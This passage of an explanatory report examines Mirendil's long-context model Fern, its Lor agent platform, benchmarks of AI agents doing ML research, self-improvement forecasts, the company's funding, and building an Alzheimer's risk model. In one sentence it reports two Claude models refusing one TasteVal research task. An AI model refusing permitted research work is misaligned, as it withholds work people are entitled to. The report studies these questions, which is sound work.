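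|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, 64 separate key-value heads | 19.7 TB | 246 |
| 60 layers, 8 shared key-value heads | 2.5 TB | 31 |
| The same with one byte per number | 1.2 TB | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3's compressed store | 0.7 TB | 9 |
| Marin's mix of short and full layers | 0.4 TB | 5 |

The last two rows apply the published designs to an input much longer than their developers intended. Marin's pretraining used inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens, and a model doesn't automatically handle inputs 150 times longer. Models usually receive information about each token's position, and training on 65,000-token inputs doesn't include positions as high as 9 million. Marin's full layers leave out this position information, which may help them handle longer inputs. A developer also needs very long texts to train on. Few documents run to millions of tokens, but large codebases and agents' records do.

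Marin's design reduces the computation needed to read a text, but that computation still grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention addresses this by first selecting the earlier passages that look relevant, then comparing the query only with those. The saving depends on the selection step using little computation, and the model misses anything that step overlooks.

A more radical option is to replace the growing store with a fixed-size memory, as Mehta and Neyshabur did in their 2022 work on long inputs. This reduces the computation needed to read a long text, but a fixed number of values can't preserve every detail of a text that keeps growing. *History Replays Itself* (Schmidhuber, 2026) reports that Gated DeltaNet, a model with this kind of memory, scored only 1.7% on six retrieval tasks with million-token inputs. Adding NoteBank, which saves selected passages as text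 and feeds them back to the model when they seem relevant, raised the score to 70.3% without any further training. The saved text took up about 1/2,600 of the space that a comparable transformer without shared heads would need for its keys and values.

*ATLAS a transformer like architecture can process a context window* describes one of the designs in between. ATLAS uses a small network as its memory and keeps training it while reading, so that a given key retrieves the right value. With 10 million tokens of input, it correctly answered 80% of the questions on BABILong, a test of reasoning about facts scattered through long texts.

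Mirendil has disclosed very little about its own method, and the efficiency gains it listed for Mirendil-Base don't explain how Fern handles 10 million tokens. In tests at that length, Fern found single facts without a mistake, which a model with only a fixed-size memory would struggle to do. Most likely some of its layers can still access the whole text, and the rest use a method that needs less computation.

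### Does Fern make use of what it reads?

A model can accept 10 million tokens without using most of them, so Mirendil first tested Fern's use of long inputs by having it predict code from the company's own repositories. Fern's predictions kept improving as the input grew to 10 million tokens. In a test like this, the model predicts the same piece of code given increasing amounts of the surrounding code. The score would get worse or stop improving if the extra text made its predictions less accurate or the model couldn't access it.

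This is evidence that distant text helps, but it doesn't show that Fern can find a particular fact. Most tokens are predictable from the lines just before them. If one token in a thousand depended on something far away, and seeing it improved the prediction by 5 bits each time, the average would improve by only 0.005 bits per token, or about 1% of Mirendil-Base's score in the earlier code-prediction test. A slight improvement could therefore come from finding a few very useful pieces of distant text or from general familiarity with the project's style. Mirendil's choice of its own code, largely written by agents, probably helped too. Agents tend to produce many similar files, so seeing distant ones helps more than it would in a tidy codebase.

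The second test was RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) describes it as 13 tasks in four categories: retrieval, tracing a chain of links, aggregation, and question answering. Mirendil reported results at 10 million tokens for three kinds of task, with 20 examples per result.

| Task | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a single item | 20 of 20 (100%) | 84% to 100% |
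| Finding one item among similar ones | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70% to 97% |
| Multi-hop questions | 9 of 20 (45%) | 26% to 66% |

In the single-item task, the text contains one sentence such as "The special number for Lisbon is 7319482", and the model has to give the number for Lisbon. The sentence is easier to spot because it has nothing to do with the text around it. The multi-key task adds similar sentences about Oslo, Lima and other cities, so the model has to pick the right number from several that look alike.

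Answering a multi-hop question requires facts from at least two places. For example, an engineer might ask, "What batch size did the run that crashed on Tuesday use?" One passage identifies run 114 as the run that crashed on Tuesday, and another, millions of tokens away, gives its batch size. The question doesn't contain the words "run 114", so the model can't look for the second passage until it has found the first.

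The difficulty of finding two facts instead of one doesn't seem to fully explain the drop. If Fern found each fact 90% of the time, it would find both 81% of the time, well above the interval for its multi-hop score. It probably fails at working out what to look for next or at putting the facts together. But models also get many such questions wrong in short texts. If Fern scored 60% on the same questions with a few thousand tokens of input, the long window would have lowered its score by only 15 points.

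The multi-hop result matters most for Mirendil's customers, because debugging usually means following one clue to another. The interval is too wide to tell whether Fern answers a quarter or two thirds of these questions correctly. With 200 examples per task, the interval would run from about 38% to 52%. Judging by the figures above, running more examples at this length isn't cheap, but a company with a $100 million cloud contract could easily afford it.

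RULER is also an easy test by current standards, at least at ordinary lengths. The essay *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* (2025) noted that most frontier models scored over 90% on it, although their recall got worse as inputs grew. Mai and Attia also warned that a model that accepts long inputs may not handle them well. According to 杨, Mirendil presented RULER as a basic check and promised fuller results later.

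Magic proposed a harder retrieval test, HashHop, in 2024. The input is a shuffled list of links between random strings, such as "k7Qx leads to m2Lp" and "m2Lp leads to t9Rz". In the hardest version, the model has to jump from the first string to the sixth without writing down the steps in between. No string stands out by its meaning, so the model has to be able to find any of them. A HashHop score for Fern would show whether it can follow a chain at 10 million tokens without help from knowledge of the world.

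### Other models with very long windows

Fern is not the first model with a window of this size. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 at 10 million tokens by February 2024 (Willison, 2024), though it offered customers at most 1 million. Refiant, a startup working to make AI models more efficient, publicly released a 10-million-token model in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026).

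| Model | Developer | Longest input in tokens | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTM-2-mini | Magic | 100 million | Announced in August 2024 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 10 million | Research result, February 2024 |
| Protea | Refiant | 10 million | Public since July 2026 |
| Fern 0.1 | Mirendil | 10 million | Early access by application |
| SubQSavant-1.4 | SubQ | 4 million | On offer in December 2026 |
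| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1 million | On general release |

The Claude figure comes from the catalogue of the cloud provider NEAR AI, which EconoTimes described in November 2026. The SubQSavant figure comes from SnipVote's *SubQSavant* (2026), an AI-written news summary that also gives a price of $0.10 per million input tokens. At that price, reading a full window would cost 40 cents, compared with roughly $22 of computing for the conventional design above. A large saving is plausible because SubQSavant uses sparse attention, but the low price doesn't show how much of the input the model misses.

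Prices at the large companies show that long prompts still cost them more to serve. According to Willison, in March 2026 OpenAI charged more for prompts above 272,000 tokens and Google for those above 200,000, while Anthropic had just dropped its surcharge. If Fern can process 10 million tokens cheaply, that would set it apart more than the size of its window, but Mirendil has not announced a price.

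### Do agents need ten million tokens?

Mirendil sees two ways to make a model more capable. More parameters let it store more knowledge, and a longer context lets it use more information about the task. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* makes the related argument that very long contexts could let models keep learning after release. For example, an agent could read the records of a thousand earlier experiments and avoid repeating the failures without being retrained.

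Researchers at Nvidia argued the opposite in November. They found that regular summaries and a keyword search usually did as well as the full context at a fraction of the cost, according to Le Fil IA's *Des chercheurs de Nvidia jugent que les très grandes fenêtres de contexte* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder. Nvidia has no obvious commercial reason to play down long contexts, since they increase demand for the chips it sells.

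Search works well when the engineer knows what to look for. If a run stopped because a chip ran out of memory, the log probably contains the words "out of memory". Search works much less well if the model got slowly worse over three days without producing an error message. Summaries have a similar weakness, because whoever writes one doesn't know which details will matter later. Fern's long window is therefore most valuable for the more puzzling failures, but these are also the cases that need several clues, where its RULER score was lowest.

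Mirendil could settle much of this by giving Fern the same hundred debugging problems twice, once with the complete records and once with summaries and a search tool. If Fern solved only a few more problems with the complete records, at fifty times the cost, most customers would choose the search tool.

### Fern's scores on agent benchmarks

Mirendil also tested Fern on four benchmarks of practical software work. Fern solved 367 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified (73.4%). That would have been an excellent score in early 2025, but much smaller models now do better. Ornith (2026), a developer of open models, reported 79.0% for its 35-billion-parameter model, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, and 76.0% for Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B.

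The benchmark has also lost most of its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Fern may also have seen some of the problems, because Mirendil-Base was trained on code from GitHub, where the projects' current code includes the fixes.

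DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, allows a better comparison. The other scores in the table are from Ornith, which published them in August.

| Model | DeepSWE |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% |
| Ornith-1.5-397B | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.2% |
| Fern 0.1 | 44.2% |

Ornith's model is within the size range that Mirendil gives for Fern, so size doesn't explain the 12-point gap. Fern's short post-training probably explains at least part of it, since Mirendil-Base predicted code better than most of its rivals. Developers also run these tests with different software around the model, which can shift a score by a few points. But Claude Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model by October, so Fern is likely further from the frontier than the table shows.

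SWE Atlas QnA, which consists of questions about how a codebase works, is the closest of the four benchmarks to Fern's purpose. Fern scored 53.2%, so an engineer would still have to check its explanations before acting on them.

Fern's weakest result was 6.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the command-line benchmark that Chai had used. This can't be compared with the scores above 80% that Ornith reported for several models, which are from version 2.1. That version can barely distinguish the best models anymore. Fern's low score may reflect the difficulty of the new tasks more than Fern's ability, but it still failed about 15 of every 16. Automated research consists largely of command-line work, though users of Mirendil's platform, Lor, can use other developers' models for it.

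## Lor and the evidence on automated AI research (autumn 2026)

Lor is Mirendil's attempt to let outsiders work the way its own researcher did on Mirendil-Base, with agents doing the hands-on work. A user can have hundreds of agents, which run on Fern or on other developers' models. Mirendil wrote in November that the company itself "runs on Lor every day". Access was then still free and by invitation only.

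### One task from start to finish

MoveTheNeedle.news gave the example of engineers who want a model that notices early on that a machine is slipping out of line. They would define the warning signs and choose the test, and Lor's agents would do the coding and the training runs.

Suppose the engineers have two years of vibration readings from 50 robot arms. They want a warning at least a day before an arm is half a millimetre off, and they set aside the data from ten arms for the final test. Some agents clean the readings, others write the training code, and others compare designs. Five kinds of model, four lengths of recording and three random starting points make 60 training runs. At two hours each, these would take five days on one chip or six hours on 20.

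On the second morning an engineer checks the agents' progress and finds a model that is right 99% of the time, which is suspiciously good. The data mistakenly included the technicians' repair notes, so the model was predicting faults that somebody had already found. She stops that agent and tells the others to leave out the notes. At the end of the week she reads the agents' report and picks two models to try on the factory floor.

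Lor has the controls for this. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, a user can follow individual agents, stop them, and examine the results before deciding which line to pursue. A user could realistically follow ten agents but not three hundred, and with that many would depend heavily on the agents' own summaries, which would omit anything the agents hadn't noticed, such as the repair notes.

The cost depends on how much chip time the agents use. The 60 runs above need 120 chip-hours, or $240 at $2 an hour. But 200 agents each using one chip continuously for three days would need 14,400 chip-hours, or nearly $29,000, not counting the language models that power them. MoveTheNeedle.news pointed out that small teams will need to know what a project costs once the free test phase ends.

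### The laboratory as the thing that improves

智东西's *狂揽80亿！前Anthropic员工押注RSI，谷歌英伟达都投了* (2026) asked whether Mirendil had already achieved recursive self-improvement. By the company's own account in October, it had not.

Mirendil's goal is broader than a model that rewrites itself. Kleiner Perkins' *mirendil building the system that builds systems* contrasted most AI labs, which "happen to use AI", with Mirendil as "a frontier lab rebuilt from scratch around AI". On this view the whole laboratory improves, including its training code, its data and Lor itself. If an agent writes a kernel that makes training 5% faster, every later experiment takes less computing time, even though the language model behind the agent hasn't changed.

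This is a sensible way to think about a company, but it would let any software firm that uses Claude to speed up its own tools claim self-improvement. A stricter test is whether each round of improvement makes the next one faster, and whether Mirendil's own models do the work. The Mirendil-Base project and Fern show how far the company has got.

| Part of the loop | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
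| Choosing what to try | A researcher decides |
| Writing the code | Agents wrote more than 99% of it |
| Running experiments and diagnosing failures | Agents do this, and the researcher steps in when necessary |
| Deciding which results to trust | A researcher decides |
| Training larger models | The recipe seems to carry over, but each step up in size needs several times as much computing |
| Using the new model to build the next one | Lor can run Fern, but it is unclear how much Fern contributes |

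The last row matters most for recursive self-improvement. If other developers' models still do most of the work in Lor, Mirendil's research speeds up when Anthropic or OpenAI releases a better model, rather than when Mirendil releases one.

### Eighteen models against a training record

The Mirendil-Base project was a single case that Mirendil ran itself, so outside tests give a better idea of how well agents do research in general. In August, the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect published one of the largest, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs with 18 models on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition.

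The aim is to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed level of prediction error in as few steps (parameter updates) as possible. The agents began with a script that needed 3,290 steps. The latest record claimed by humans was 2,600. The agents knew that a better method existed but not what it was. Most of the improvements that worked were to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates.

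Each agent had eight Nvidia H200 chips and instructions never to stop or ask for help. Prime Intellect cut off their internet access because it suspected that agents in its earlier experiments had relied too much on other people's entries. To claim a record, an agent had to run its training recipe eight times from random starting points that it couldn't change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of the official 3.28, which left about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck.

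For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about a day, and continued the most promising one. The table shows selected results. The human record takes 690 fewer steps than the starting script, and the fourth column gives the share of that reduction the agent achieved.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
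| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3, in Prime Intellect's software | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Kimi K3, in Kimi's software | 3,135 | 2,974 | 46% | 5.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12% | 1.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 came close to the human record without help. It saved 280 steps on the first day but only 284 over the next seven and a half days, as one would expect if the easy improvements run out first.

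The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Two runs of the same model ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 at that point could be due to chance. Its final lead was much larger, partly because it had three times as much agent time. But time doesn't explain all the differences, since GPT-5.6 Sol had six days and still finished well behind Opus 5. When Prime Intellect gave every model the same budget of time, experiments or output tokens, Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led. The two results for Kimi K3 are too close to show that Prime Intellect's own software is better.

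### Same ideas, different experimenters

According to Prime Intellect, nearly all the models found the same ideas but tested them differently. A training run's result depends partly on its random starting point, so a good change can look bad in a single run. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one disappointing run, or attributed a crash in their own code to the idea they were testing. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments from three starting points and used eight only when success looked likely.

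They also revisited old results. Opus 5 returned to a setting it had already tuned, found that a different value now worked better, and set a new record with it. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that worsened results individually but improved them together.

Prime Intellect had told the agents how much results vary by chance, but its figure was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the variation themselves. In 42 they also discovered that the same recipe gives slightly different results even from the same starting point, because the chips don't always add numbers in the same order. Prime Intellect had deliberately left this out of the instructions. This variation is much smaller than the variation between starting points, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes from one starting point and detect a smaller improvement for the same money.

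An experiment by Kimi K3 illustrates why agents still need to test their ideas in real training runs. One part of the optimizer evens out the strength of an update across directions, ideally to 1 in each. With the standard settings, the strengths ranged from 0.68 to 1.13. K3 built a small simulation and found settings that narrowed the range to between 0.98 and 1.00. But when it trained the language model with these settings, the loss was 3.2890, compared with 3.2868 for the standard ones, so the new settings were no better and perhaps slightly worse.

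None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether this was a limit of the models or of the competition, where many small improvements can win. It also did not strongly believe that the winning tricks would work when training a full-sized model. Mirendil-Base is at least 800 times larger than the model in the speedrun.

Results also depend heavily on the set-up. Prime Intellect cited NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology, in which agents had 2.7 days on eight older chips and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. Speedruns are also becoming a standard test, so developers will be tempted to train their models for them. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, used a low-budget version as one of five tasks when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

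### TasteVal

In the speedrun, the same agent chose the experiments and wrote the code, so a bad result could come from poor choices or poor code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure only the choice of experiments. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and tests the last two.

The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, called the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and isn't told whether it is working for a model or a human. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in all, whichever comes first.

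Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar, unused one. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and its prediction error in each language counts equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving every language an equal share means repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher has to find out whether to repeat it that much and how much spam to filter out. Mirendil's agents had to make similar decisions when they chose the data for Mirendil-Base.

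For comparison, 24 human experts did the tasks with the same Coder and limits. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each had 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field beforehand. They weren't allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

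multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip-hours the model needed to reach it

The multiplier is the expert's time to reach a given score divided by the model's, where the score is the worse of their two final results. If the expert finished at a certain score after 40 hours and the model reached it after 16, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 16 = 2.5. If the model finished with a worse score after 40 hours, and the expert had passed that score after 10, it is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average multipliers across tasks with a geometric mean, so 8 and 0.5 average to 2. They use intermediate reference models to place the oldest and newest models on the same scale.

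| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Best expert attempt | 1 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Opus 5.5 therefore matched the best expert with less than half the computing, at an average cost of $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for an expert. The comparison favors the experts, because the human standard was the best of about three attempts, while the model's figure is an average over all its attempts. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused one of the eight tasks, though leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes Opus 5.5's score (2.25).

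The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Both can be true if progress within a task flattens out, because a large saving in computing can then come with a fairly small gain in quality. Suppose an expert scores 100 after 20 hours and 105 after 40. A model that reaches 105 after 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, but its score at that point is only 5% higher than the expert's.

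### What TasteVal leaves out

Scientific problems seldom come with a fast, reliable score. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, so the models had to make up their own tests. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts, who still had the score, might also have done worse without it. Still, the results suggest that the most valuable thing the robot engineers could contribute to their project is a good test.

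The models also handled random variation worse than the experts did. The best humans measured at the start how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment from another starting point. In Prime Intellect's test the best models were careful about this, perhaps because its rules covered random variation and required eight runs. If so, a platform like Lor could gain a lot by requiring repeated runs.

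Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether the models had produced new ideas by having Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. It found no inventions in these or in some 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. Most submissions by strong models combined published methods. But the human submissions contained no inventions either. Combining known methods is probably the best strategy with 40 hours on one chip, so the result is weak evidence about whether models could invent something if a task needed it.

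More important for Lor, TasteVal allows only one experiment at a time. Hundreds of agents can run many experiments at once, but they then learn less from each before starting the next. They can also interfere with one another. In one of Prime Intellect's runs, a model that had started several helper agents detected an unexpected change in its code and identified a helper's edits to the shared files as a possible cause. It later instructed its helpers to analyse only. Neither test shows whether three hundred agents get much more done than ten, which a customer of Lor would want to know.

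### Choosing the problem

Both tests also gave the agents a problem to solve, whereas Mirendil's researcher chose the directions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers people later published in four areas, including automated research. The agents fell well short of the human researchers. They were fairly good at finding the general directions a field was working on but much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches people pursued.

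That comparison would count a brilliant proposal as a miss if nobody else had thought of it. People also disagree about which ideas are good. Anthropic built a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, selected so that experienced researchers would tend to prefer the same proposal in each pair. It estimated that another researcher would agree with the set's answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If experts disagree this often even about pairs selected for agreement, it will be hard to tell when an agent is good enough to choose problems by itself.

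### Will computing or judgement be the limit?

Once agents make research labour cheap, progress is limited by something else, such as the supply of chips. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week but only enough staff to prepare 20. Agents could raise the number to 100. After that, more agents would help only if they chose better experiments. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, the laboratory finds five improvements a week. If better judgement raises the rate to one in ten, it finds ten, as many as it would by doubling its chips.

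So judgement can partly replace computing, and the disagreement is about how much. One way to run fewer experiments is to predict their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given the earlier results in the same attempt. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030, so agents will still need real experiments for a while.

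Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. Its efficiency rose by 38%, though the uncertainty interval for that gain includes zero, and its total cost rose by 53%.

The argument that computing is the limit is strongest for large models. In the example task with nine languages, one training run takes about 10¹⁷ operations by the earlier rule of thumb, or roughly four minutes on an H100 (somewhat more in practice), so an agent can be wrong dozens of times and still do well. But some questions, such as whether a recipe stays stable at several trillion parameters, need a run that takes months. If the full run of Mirendil-Base-XL costs something like $80 million, as estimated earlier, Mirendil can't afford to try ten versions of it. TasteVal doesn't test decisions about runs that are too expensive to repeat.

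Judgement might instead improve quickly enough to keep progress going on a fixed number of chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the extreme version a "taste-only singularity", in which better judgement alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the group's model with its August settings, the estimated chance of this rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the trend continues and also holds for large-scale research, and that the ability to choose problems improves just as fast.

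They also applied their result to a model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which measures AI capability in points on an index from Epoch AI. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the real effect at about 9%, leaving out research taste. In TasteVal, the multiplier doubled every 4.6 points, or about 16% more effective computing for experiments per point. Adding this makes progress self-sustaining for most plausible values, but only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only under the more optimistic assumptions, and not at all once experiments account for more than about 30%.

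Mirendil's finances before the November round were probably near that unfavourable case. On the rough figures used earlier for the Google contract, it would have spent $33 million a year on computing and $20 million on 20 employees, so employees would have accounted for more than a third of the total. If half the computing went to experiments, experiments accounted for about 31%. The Mirendil-Base project looks much better on this measure, because one researcher's salary for three and a half months is about 3% of $10 million. But that researcher still decided what the agents should try. In this model, the researcher's control over those decisions matters more than the salary, because better AI judgement speeds up only the experiments that AI directs.

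## The billion-dollar round and the promise to science (November 2026)

Mirendil announced a $1 billion Series A on 12 November 2026, less than five months after its seed round. Kleiner Perkins and Clearlake Capital led the round. Mirendil named seven other participants: Battery Ventures, Doerr Capital, Gil & Co, Google, M13, Pear VC and S32. The list doesn't include Andreessen Horowitz or Nvidia, which both backed the seed round, but it ends with "other new and existing investors", so either may have invested again.

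Google is now both a shareholder and a supplier, so some of its investment will probably come back as cloud fees.

EconoTimes noted that Mirendil gave no detailed spending plan. Most of the money will probably go to computing. By the earlier rough estimates, staff cost $20 million a year and the full training run of Mirendil-Base-XL cost $80 million. At that price, $1 billion would pay for about 12 such runs.

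### What a $5 billion valuation assumes

The Wall Street Journal reported a $5 billion valuation, citing people familiar with the deal, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. Mirendil itself didn't announce one. That is five times the June valuation, but the seed investors' shares probably gained only about fourfold. If both valuations include the new money, the company was worth $1 billion after the seed round and $4 billion just before the Series A. If neither does, those values were $1.2 billion and $5 billion.

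Rojas wrote that September reports already described Mirendil as being in talks to raise up to $1 billion at the same $5 billion valuation. The price therefore doesn't seem to be a response to the Mirendil-Base results that the company published in October, though investors may have seen early results in private.

Investors were paying similar prices for similar companies. Recursive Superintelligence, which also wants AI to improve itself, raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*. Applied Compute, which builds custom AI agents for businesses, raised $350 million at $3.25 billion, according to Law360's *Latham-Led AI Startup Valued At $3.25B After Funding Round*. Mirendil's valuation is therefore normal for this market, though investors may be misjudging what these companies are worth.

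There is no disclosed revenue to compare it with, and neither Lor nor Fern has a public price. A rough calculation shows how much the company would eventually have to sell. If the new investors want a return of 30% a year for five years, the company has to be worth

$5 billion × 1.3⁵ ≈ $18.6 billion

by late 2031. At ten times annual revenue, a generous multiple for a software company, that means sales of nearly $1.9 billion a year, or about 18,600 laboratories paying $100,000 each. And this assumes certain success. If the investors see a one-in-three chance of success and expect to lose everything otherwise, the successful outcome has to be three times as large, which takes about 56,000 laboratories.

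Mirendil might also keep less of each sale than most software companies do. Rojas reported that Lor runs Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models alongside open models and Mirendil's own. When a customer's agents use Claude, someone has to pay Anthropic, as well as pay for the chips that run the experiments. If Mirendil paid those bills and they came to half its revenue, investors would be unlikely to value it at ten times revenue.

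Sales to university laboratories alone are unlikely to support this valuation. The investors are probably counting on AI engineers and large companies as customers, or on a bigger company buying Mirendil for its staff and software.

There is no result to report yet on Mirendil's original promise to biology and materials science. Neither its funding announcement nor the press accounts of the round name a customer, a scientific user or a discovery. The promise can still be tested indirectly, by looking at what it takes to build a scientific model and how much of that work Mirendil's agents could do.

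### Building a model of Alzheimer's risk

Mirendil argues that scientists have good problems and data but no machine-learning engineers. Its own job advertisements offer such engineers starting salaries of up to $500,000, according to *Don’t Be Afraid of Self-Improving AI, Says a16z-Backed Startup Mirendil* (Wright, 2026), which is more than many academic grants provide in a year. In The Next Web's summary, Mirendil claims that a project like Neyshabur's example, the model of Alzheimer's risk, would take days instead of months.

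The laboratory first needs data on people whose later health it knows. Mayo Clinic's *Predicting Alzheimer's Before It Starts* describes a model built on data from more than 5,500 participants in a long-running study of ageing. The model uses a person's age, sex, genetic makeup and a brain scan that shows deposits of the protein amyloid. Hospital records are cheaper and cover far more people, but they seldom include an amyloid scan. UF Health's *Using artificial intelligence and patient medical records to predict Alzheimer's disease* describes a 2023 University of Florida project whose comparison group alone had nearly 1.04 million patients.

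Next, somebody has to define the labels, the answers that the model learns to predict, and this is a medical decision. The Mayo model predicts mild cognitive impairment or dementia, within ten years or over the rest of a person's life, and not every case of either is due to Alzheimer's. A stricter definition based on amyloid would label some of the same people differently. People who die or leave the study are also harder to label. A woman who had no symptoms when she left after four years can't count as a healthy ten-year case, but leaving her out would discard four years of information.

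Statisticians have a standard way to use such incomplete records, the Cox proportional hazards model. It gives each person a score, s, from their age, genes and other measurements, and assumes that the score multiplies the rate at which people fall ill:

risk within ten years = 1 − S₀^exp(s)

Here S₀ is the share of people with a score of 0 who are still free of the disease after ten years. If S₀ is 0.9, their risk is 10%. For someone whose measurements triple the rate, exp(s) is 3 and the risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. In the traditional version, s is a weighted sum of the measurements. A more flexible version called XGBoost Cox computes s with many small decision trees.

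Training is the quickest part. A statistician could fit the traditional model to a handful of measurements from 5,500 people in minutes on a laptop. It is harder to exclude information that wouldn't be available when a doctor makes the prediction. The Florida researchers tested their models on records up to the time of diagnosis, and also on records that stopped one, three or five years earlier. By the time of diagnosis, a patient's record may include memory tests or a prescription for a dementia drug, which make the disease easy to predict but the prediction useless. Relying on them repeats the mistake of including the technicians' repair notes in the robot example.

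Finally, the laboratory has to test the model on new patients, ideally from somewhere else. For example, according to the British health database UK Biobank, an Italian-led team trained two Alzheimer's models, one of them an XGBoost Cox model, on a separate research database called ADNI and is now checking how accurately they predict the disease in UK Biobank's participants. Without a second group like this, the laboratory would have to wait ten years to test a ten-year prediction.

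A model can fail this test even if its training went perfectly. According to Technology Networks, Vijaya Kolachalama and two co-authors have described how unrepresentative collections of brain scans could lead doctors to miss the disease in minority patients. Adding more agents doesn't fix this if the missing patients were never scanned. The effect of a gene variant such as APOE4, a major risk factor, may also differ between ethnic groups.

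Even good accuracy may not be enough. In a group of 1,000 people, 50 of whom will develop the disease, a model that catches 80% of future patients and wrongly flags 20% of the others would flag 40 people correctly and 190 wrongly. Only 17% of those flagged would fall ill. A doctor has to decide whether finding those 40 justifies worrying 190 healthy people or sending them for expensive scans.

| Step | What agents could do | What people still have to do |
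|---|---|---|
| Data | Convert files to one format, find errors and gaps | Recruit participants, take scans and blood samples, get consent |
| Labels | Apply the definition to every record | Choose the definition |
| Training | Write the code, compare models, look for leaks | Decide which mistakes matter most |
| New patients | Run the model and calculate its error rates | Get access to another group, or wait |
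| Use in a clinic | Draft the documentation | Show that patients benefit, and get approval |

Agents could take over nearly all the training and much of the data processing, but these steps don't usually take years. If collecting data takes three years, building the model ten months and following new patients two years, the project lasts 70 months. Cutting the model-building to one month shortens the project by 13%, to 61 months. If records for both groups of patients already exist and getting access to them takes two months, the same nine-month saving cuts the project from 12 months to three. Neyshabur's example therefore works best for a hospital that already has years of good records and hasn't had the staff to use them.

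### Where the effort went in two recent models

In April 2026, the Picower Institute at MIT announced a much more ambitious Alzheimer's model, FINGERS-7B, which combines data on the lifestyle, medical history, genes and proteins of tens of thousands of people at risk of the disease. It estimates a person's risk, when their memory might start to decline and which treatments or changes of habit are most likely to help, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Found the Key to Pre-Symptom Alzheimer’s*.

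The work took a team of AI researchers, physicians and other scientists only ten months from first funding to release. That supports Mirendil's case in one respect, because an ordinary hospital doesn't have AI researchers to assign to such a project. Computing was probably not the obstacle. If "7B" stands for 7 billion parameters, as it usually does, training on 100 billion tokens would take about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which would cost around $6,000 at the prices assumed earlier.

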